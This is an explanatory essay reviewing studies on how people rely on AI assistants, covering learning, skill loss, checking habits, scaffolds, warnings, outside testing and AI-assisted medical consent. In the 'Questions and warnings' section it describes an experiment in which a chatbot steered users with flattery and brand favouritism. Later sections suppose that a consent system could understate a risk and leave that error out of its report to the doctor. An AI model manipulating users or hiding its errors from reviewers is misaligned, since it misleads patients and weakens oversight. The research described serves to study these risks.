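PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that the participants had no great stake in the topics and that their pay did not depend on the quality of the advice. Someone with a serious illness might question an assistant much more closely than a paid volunteer would. Shallow knowledge is also good enough for many purposes, but it makes checking harder. People often spot a mistake because it conflicts with something else they know, and a person who has read only the summary has less to compare it with.

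### Tutors that give or withhold answers

If learning suffers because pupils skip the work, a tutor that makes them do it should be safer. GPT Tutor's results in Turkey fit this idea, as do the higher scores of people who asked for hints in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that AI mentoring can help disadvantaged students manage their own learning when it focuses on strategy and is set up not to give answers.

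But an AI can also teach by giving a full solution, if the pupil studies the steps. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a 2024 experiment with 274 people. Those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT, based on worked solutions, had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. Two of Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned in a similar way from code they had not written.

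*The calculator analogy* reviews four meta-analyses of AI in education from 2025 and describes the overall picture as generally positive, with important caveats. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a 2026 meta-analysis of randomised trials, combines 12 studies of personalised learning aids based on language models. On average, the aids raised students' knowledge scores by 0.53 standard deviations, a measure of how spread out scores are. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. The reviewers rate the certainty of this result as very low. They estimate that the effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.81 to 1.88 standard deviations, so a university can't tell from this result whether its own students would gain or lose.

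### Abilities lost

Evidence that AI makes people lose abilities they already had is much thinner. The best-known study comes from medicine and concerns a narrow image-reading system, not a general assistant. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after.

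A before-and-after comparison like this can mislead if the patients change. If doctors found adenomas in 40% of older patients and 15% of younger ones, a drop in the share of older patients from 54% to 30% would lower the overall rate from about 28% to about 22% with no change in anyone's skill. These figures are invented, and such a large shift would be surprising, but Margondai and colleagues report that the patients in the two periods did differ in ways that affect detection. The study included only 19 doctors and did not report how long they took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they look for growths. Other measures, such as the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. The result justifies a better study but does not prove that the doctors lost skill.

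Surveys of AI users are weaker evidence still. Gerlich (2025) studied 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more did worse on measures of critical thinking. In a survey by Lee and colleagues, 319 knowledge workers described 936 uses of generative AI, and those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. Both results are correlations. *Offloading items from memory* describes experiments in which people with poorer memories offloaded more. If people who find critical thinking difficult likewise use AI more, heavy users would score worse even if AI had not harmed their thinking. The workers in Lee and colleagues' survey may have thought less because their tasks needed less thought, and they may have misremembered how much thinking they did.

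A small brain-recording study by Kosmyna and colleagues has attracted more attention than its evidence deserves. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54 adults in the study wrote three 20-minute essays over four months, some with a language model, some with a search engine and some unaided. Those who used the language model showed weaker connections between brain regions while writing, and in the first session 83% of them could not quote accurately from the essay they had just finished. Only 18 participants returned for a further session, in which they switched methods. A later comment by Kohrs and colleagues documents problems in the study's analysis and reporting.

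Even if the measurements are sound, they don't show that anyone lost an ability. It isn't surprising that people remember little of a text that a machine largely wrote for them, or that their brains do less while it writes. To show a loss, the researchers would have to find that these people wrote or remembered worse on their own than they did before using the model, and that the decline lasted after they stopped using it.

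Jolakoski and colleagues conclude that early research on AI has not established any lasting decline after people stop using it. There is little of that research. When Žnidarič and colleagues reviewed studies of digital technology's harmful effects, only 21 of the 584 empirical papers they found were about AI, and most of those 21 relied on self-reports. Because the reviewers deliberately excluded benefits, their review can't show whether AI does more harm than good.

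Companies' records of AI use can't fill the gap either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that these records cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using abilities they already have. A company can see that a junior programmer finished a task with AI, but not whether she could now do a similar one alone. Experiments can test this, but so far they have involved only small groups over short periods.

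Pilots have relied on autopilots for decades, so researchers have had longer to study the problem in aviation. Margondai and colleagues cite Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that automation leaves pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Autopilots are very different from assistants that answer questions, so the finding may not carry over. If it does, a pharmacist who relies on an assistant might still measure and label medicines correctly but become slower to notice when its advice is wrong for a patient.

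## How a person can rely on an assistant and still think for themselves

A pharmacist who fears that relying on an assistant will make her slow to notice bad advice could stop using it, but she would lose its help with the questions it answers well. Most proposals for avoiding this choice change when people consult an assistant, how developers design it, or who tests it. Experiments support a few of these proposals, and ordinary reasoning supports others. Some that sounded sensible failed when researchers tried them.

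### Habits that users can adopt

The simplest habit is to attempt a question before asking it. A user writes down her answer and how sure she is, asks the assistant without mentioning her view, and then compares the two answers. This gives her some practice and an opinion that the assistant hasn't influenced, so a disagreement is a useful sign that she should check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists anchoring on the first suggestion among the mental shortcuts behind overreliance on automated systems, and someone who already has an answer is less prone to it. But once she has committed to an answer, she may be more prone to another shortcut on the list, favouring information that confirms what she already believes.

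*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies that support the habit. In one, Wong and Qiu had students come up with ideas before consulting a language model. The students did no better at first, but they gained the most on a later task without AI. In the other, Zhi, Kumar and Lee found that people who began their work without a language model thought more critically and remembered the material better, if they had enough time. People can learn with less effort, though. In a third study, people who practised cover letters with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples worked less hard, but later wrote better letters unaided than people who had received feedback from human editors. An attempt is also of little use to someone who knows nothing about the subject, as with the woman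 and her two medicines.

Users can also check a random sample of answers, which gives them a better estimate of how often the assistant is wrong than checking only the answers that look suspicious. Suppose 40 of an assistant's 1,000 answers to a user are wrong. She doubts a quarter of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, so she checks those 58 and finds 10 errors. If she treats the 58 answers as typical, she will think the assistant is wrong 17% of the time. If she assumes that every answer she didn't check was right, she will put the error rate at 1%. The true rate is 4%, and a random sample of 60 answers would contain two or three errors on average. A sample of that size still gives only a rough estimate, since about 9% of such samples would contain no errors.

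To choose at random, she could roll two dice before reading each answer and look the answer up whenever the total is three, which happens on average once in 18 rolls. Most of these checks will be of correct answers. In this example, checking suspicious-looking answers finds about four times as many errors per check, so she should do that too, but tally those checks separately from the random ones. Some users' suspicions are less useful than hers, since participants in Yazan and colleagues' study checked right and wrong answers about equally often.

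People may not notice that a skill is fading or failing to develop, so it makes sense to decide in advance which ones to keep. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) suggest in *Autonomy by Design* that people regularly do some tasks without AI, as pilots and doctors already train to maintain their skills. They wouldn't apply this to every skill. Few adults need to practise mental arithmetic, for example, because calculators are very reliable and their serious failures are easy to spot. A skill needs more protection if the AI system's mistakes are hard to see, if a mistake could do serious harm, or if the person is still learning. So a pharmacist should sometimes review a prescription before she sees the assistant's view, but she can let it draft her letters to suppliers. Her reviews will take longer when she does them this way. Buijsman and colleagues also know of no empirical results on whether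 such training helps people cope with failures they can't easily see.

A user can also ask for the strongest case against the answer she received. This may counteract an assistant's tendency to agree with her and expose an assumption in her question. She could start a new conversation, so that the earlier answer doesn't affect the reply, and ask what would make combining the two medicines unsafe and for whom. The reply might mention liver disease or a third medicine. But a language model can produce a fluent argument for almost any position, so a persuasive reply is little evidence that the first answer was wrong. The reply is more useful as a list of facts she can look up.

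### Software that makes people plan

Good habits are hard to keep when an instant answer is available, so some researchers build them into the software. Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft tested a "metacognitive scaffold", a set of controls that prompt users to think about what they are trying to do. In their study, 297 American adults wrote two briefs, one on whether a city should give its employees a four-day week and the other on how a company should introduce hybrid work. Everyone had an assistant based on GPT-5.3 and a document they could edit.

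For the first brief, 153 of them also had the scaffold. After typing a request, they saw a panel with questions about what message they wanted to convey, to whom, with what effect and in how much depth. A second panel then showed ways to analyse the problem, a structure and points to consider, all generated for that request. The assistant used their choices when it helped them write the brief. Participants wrote the second brief without the scaffold, and three days later the researchers asked them what they had written about.

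| | Scaffold for the first brief | No scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Time on second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Mental load during first brief (1 to 10) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Clarity and structure of prompts for second brief (0 to 39) | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Recalled topic of first brief | 65% | 46% |
| Recalled topic of second brief | 54% | 38% |

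The scaffold group also wrote better briefs. When a language model graded all 594 briefs on a scale from 1 to 4, the group's advantage was 0.09 points on the first brief and 0.07 on the second. It was 0.44 and 0.43 when human raters scored 107 of the briefs. The raters saw headings and other formatting, which the researchers had removed before the model graded the text, so presentation may partly explain why the human scores showed a larger advantage.

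The results on memory are weaker than they look. Only 159 people answered the later survey, and the researchers gave credit for naming the topic of either brief. Participants still had the assistant for the second brief, so the study shows they learned to direct it better but doesn't show whether they could write better without it. The researchers did not test whether the scaffold helped people notice mistakes.

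People who used the scaffold rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control of it. Many might switch the scaffold off if it were optional. Participants were strongly tempted to do less work even in this study, which offered a bonus for the best briefs. In the second task, 40% of them pasted in the task's wording as a prompt, including 37% of those who had used the scaffold.

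### Questions and warnings

Another proposal is to turn explanations into questions, which leaves the last step of the reasoning to the user. An assistant might ask the woman, "If the body breaks these medicines down in different ways, is one likely to slow the breakdown of the other?" Buijsman and colleagues cite tests in which popular methods of explaining an AI system's outputs did not help people reject wrong outputs or accept right ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Danry and colleagues in which people judged logic more accurately when an AI system framed its explanation as a question than when it gave a causal explanation.

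This method works better for reasoning than for facts. The woman can draw the conclusion herself, but she still has to take the assistant's word for how her body breaks down the medicines. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour, in which an AI "Knowledge-Building Partner" helps people inquire without claiming authority and leaves reflective control to them. Someone who knows little about a subject may be unable to do their share of the work.

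The choice of question can also affect how well people catch an AI's errors. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people plans and drafts that an AI system had written for five tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before making a final judgement, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some answered no questions. Those asked about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and those asked "what if" accepted the most. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. Participants still rated the "what if" questions as more helpful.

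Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. People relied less on wrong AI advice when the software forced them to think before accepting a suggestion, but they tended to dislike the most effective versions. A designer who chose features by user ratings alone might therefore remove the ones that work best.

More effort doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* had 150 people plan a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used flattery, favouritism towards a brand and other tricks to steer them. People without protection followed the steered advice 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those who saw a warning from a separate monitoring program at the relevant moment. Another group saw the same warnings but also had to write a reply, and did not do detectably better than people with no protection. The researchers suggest that writing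 took attention away from the advice, but they didn't test this. With only 30 people in each group, they could also have missed a small benefit.

The researchers also briefed some people about such tricks in advance. These people flagged more of the tricks than the others did, but the difference could be due to chance. They also didn't follow the advice significantly less often than people with no protection. The warnings that required no reply changed what people did, but people who saw them didn't report detectably more manipulation. These warnings may have protected people's decisions without helping them understand what was happening. Participants made each of these decisions just after a manipulative message, so the experiment can't show whether warnings would also make people reject good advice.

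### Honest uncertainty and links to passages

A warning is most useful if it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and puts a warning on 40 of the wrong ones and 95 of the right ones. A user who checks the 135 answers with warnings will find 40 of the errors, and only about 1% of the remaining answers will be wrong. If the assistant instead puts warnings on half of the right answers, she has to check 515 answers to find the same 40 errors, and she will probably stop paying attention to the warnings long before she finishes.

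Marchal and colleagues want interfaces to show what kind of support a claim has, with one marker for a consensus of good peer-reviewed research and another for a summary of blogs. They also want AI systems to say when a conclusion would no longer hold, which would help the woman if she had liver disease. They did not test these features, and they acknowledge that long explanations can confuse users or give them misplaced confidence.

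Buijsman and colleagues propose adding warnings when a case differs from those a system learned from, or involves facts the system can't take into account. One of their examples is NarxCare, which predicts whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted. It uses the patient's purchase history, which can include painkillers bought for a pet. A note that a vet prescribed them would give the doctor a reason to doubt the prediction.

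Links to sources address a different problem, which is that users often can't see what an answer is based on. Many links open a long document that few people will search. A link to the exact sentence in the medicine leaflet would cut the time needed to check from minutes to seconds, and so make checking worthwhile for less serious questions. Such a link is safer than a general verification button like the one Liao and Sundar tested, because the user can judge the passage herself. She still has to open it when the stakes justify it, and read a little further. If the linked sentence says that most adults can take the two medicines together, the next one may list the people who can't.

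### Testing by outsiders

A user's own checks can't establish that an assistant is highly reliable, but if outsiders test assistants and publish the error rates, she can base her trust on their work. In Goldberg's example, a shopper trusts a kitchen thermometer in the same way. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, which sells assistants, propose minimum standards of competence for each field that an AI system must meet before it is widely used. Experts would supervise the tests, which would include deliberate attempts to make the system fail. Marchal and colleagues also want tests of whether a system stays accurate as facts change, because most existing tests use fixed lists of questions.

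Published error rates need to be specific. An assistant that is wrong about 1% of common pairs of medicines and 20% of rare pairs has an overall error rate of about 2% if one question in twenty concerns a rare pair. That figure would badly mislead someone taking a rare pair. Separating harmless errors from dangerous ones would also help, since a wrong approval date and a wrong dose otherwise count the same.

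Testing by experts is slow, and a developer may have replaced the system by the time the results appear. As a remedy, Marchal and colleagues propose a public log of significant updates and of retractions of false outputs. The woman could learn from a log that a new version exists, but not whether the old error rate still applies to it. Somebody also has to decide what error rate is acceptable, and testing can't settle that. A strict standard might keep a useful assistant from people who have no pharmacist nearby.

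Institutions can also make it risky to disagree with an AI system. According to Buijsman and colleagues, doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises can be labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences. Even if the system rarely made mistakes, this risk would give doctors a strong reason to ignore their own judgement. Outside testing of a system therefore does more for autonomy when people can overrule the system without being penalised.

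### Scaffolded consent in medicine

Assistants may also increase people's autonomy. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) argue for this in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, a paper on informed consent, which is a patient's agreement to treatment after learning about its risks and alternatives. They note that a house buyer reads property websites, talks to relatives and gets legal advice, whereas formal consent typically centres on a single conversation with a doctor. On their "scaffolded" account, such supports are part of what makes a decision autonomous, so better support can make a patient more autonomous.

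Their proposed process has four steps:

1. The patient discusses her goals and values with a doctor, who introduces the AI system.
2. She talks to the system in her own time about the treatment and what matters to her.
3. The system writes a report on her questions and concerns, and on anything she may not have understood.
4. The doctor reads the report, discusses the remaining problems with her and confirms her consent.

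The process could help patients understand more and choose what to ask. Allen and colleagues point out that patients often keep questions to themselves because they don't want to waste a doctor's time. A singer considering a throat operation might never ask about small changes to her voice, but the subject could come up if a system prompted her to say what she would most hate to lose.

*Consent-GPT*, an earlier paper on the same idea, reports studies in which patients spent longer in consent conversations with AI systems and remained satisfied and well informed about the procedure. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the patients' decisions matched their values better. Some patients will also click through the process as they do with terms and conditions, and doctors may get worse at explaining treatments. Allen and colleagues think some loss of that skill could be acceptable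 if patients make better decisions overall, and compare the worry to Socrates' complaint about writing.

### Reflecting with the system one is judging

A patient who reflects with the help of an AI system may have no independent check on it. Suppose the system understates the risk to the singer's voice and then asks whether she is comfortable with that risk. She could reason carefully from a false figure to a decision that fits her values, and explain it well. *Accountability for large language models in health care*, a response to the consent proposal, adds that a confident tone and orderly presentation can affect decisions even when the facts are right. It asks hospitals to tell patients that AI is shaping the information they see, and to decide in advance who is responsible if this leads to a poor decision.

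An assistant may influence people's opinions without their noticing. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about social media with an assistant biased for or against it. Participants' posts and later opinions tended to move towards the assistant's view. Only 10% of participants detected the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it didn't.

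Allen and colleagues reply that influence is unavoidable, because doctors also have to present information in some order. Drug marketing and payment schemes can influence doctors too, and researchers can audit a language model's wording more systematically than a doctor's. The comparison is fair for one patient and one doctor. But doctors make different mistakes, so a second opinion can catch one doctor's error, whereas one widely used system may give thousands of patients the same misleading account.

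They also suggest five ways to tell support from steering: whether the patient's choice fits her stated values, whether it stays the same when she reconsiders, whether she remembers the key facts, whether she feels the decision was hers, and whether she can explain it. A patient who believes a false figure could do well on four of these. Only the memory test would reveal the error, and only if someone other than the system wrote the answer key.

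The doctor's review at the end is the main protection, but the doctor starts from a report that the system wrote. If the system has misled a patient, the report may not list that error among her misunderstandings. Before opening the report, doctors could ask patients to explain the main risks in their own words. This would make the review more independent, but it would take some of the time that the system was supposed to save.

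Breast cancer screening is one example of how a person can use an AI system and still work independently. In a Swedish study that Buijsman and colleagues describe, one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan separately, and either could send the patient for further tests. This found more cancers than the usual two radiologists and was more efficient. The radiologist kept practising the whole task and never saw the AI system's result before judging the scan.

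A second AI system could serve as a partial check, like the monitoring program in *AI Watchdog*. The monitor might make the same mistakes as the first system, and its warnings are also a form of persuasion, so *AI Watchdog* calls for independent audits of the monitor. It also calls for running the monitor on the user's own device, because a company that could read every conversation might learn which users are easiest to steer.

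The singer can partly check for herself what the system suggests about her values. She can tell whether "I would rather keep my voice than avoid a second operation" sounds like her, even if the system suggested the words. But people sometimes form their priorities while making a decision, and a system that leads this conversation could influence those priorities. She might therefore talk to a friend who knows her, or to another patient who has had the operation, before she settles on an answer.

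### The two medicines at low and high stakes

Suppose the woman asks her assistant whether her cough medicine comes in a sugar-free version, and it says yes. She wants one only because she dislikes the sweet taste, so a wrong answer would mean a wasted trip to the shop. She can reasonably believe the assistant without first trying to answer the question herself or checking a source, because a mistake would do little harm and the question involves no skill she wants to keep. If she is keeping a record of random checks and her dice come up three, she looks the answer up on the manufacturer's website.

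She takes a few minutes to check more carefully whether she can take the cough medicine with her daily medicine. Before asking the assistant, she copies the active ingredients from both boxes, because either of them could mix up similar brand names. She includes her allergies, other medicines and any liver or kidney disease, and asks whether the medicines interact instead of asking for reassurance. When the assistant says that they don't, she asks what would make the combination unsafe, then reads the section on other medicines in both leaflets.

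If the leaflets are clear and agree with the assistant, and nothing on its list of dangers applies to her, she can reasonably take both medicines. She still depends on the assistant and on the people who wrote the leaflets, but she has chosen where to look and knows what would change her mind. If a leaflet contains a warning she can't interpret, or if a small change in the level of her daily medicine in her blood can be dangerous, she should call the pharmacist. She should ask her question before mentioning what the assistant said, so that the assistant's answer doesn't influence the pharmacist's. If the pharmacy is closed, waiting until morning will usually mean a night of coughing at worst.
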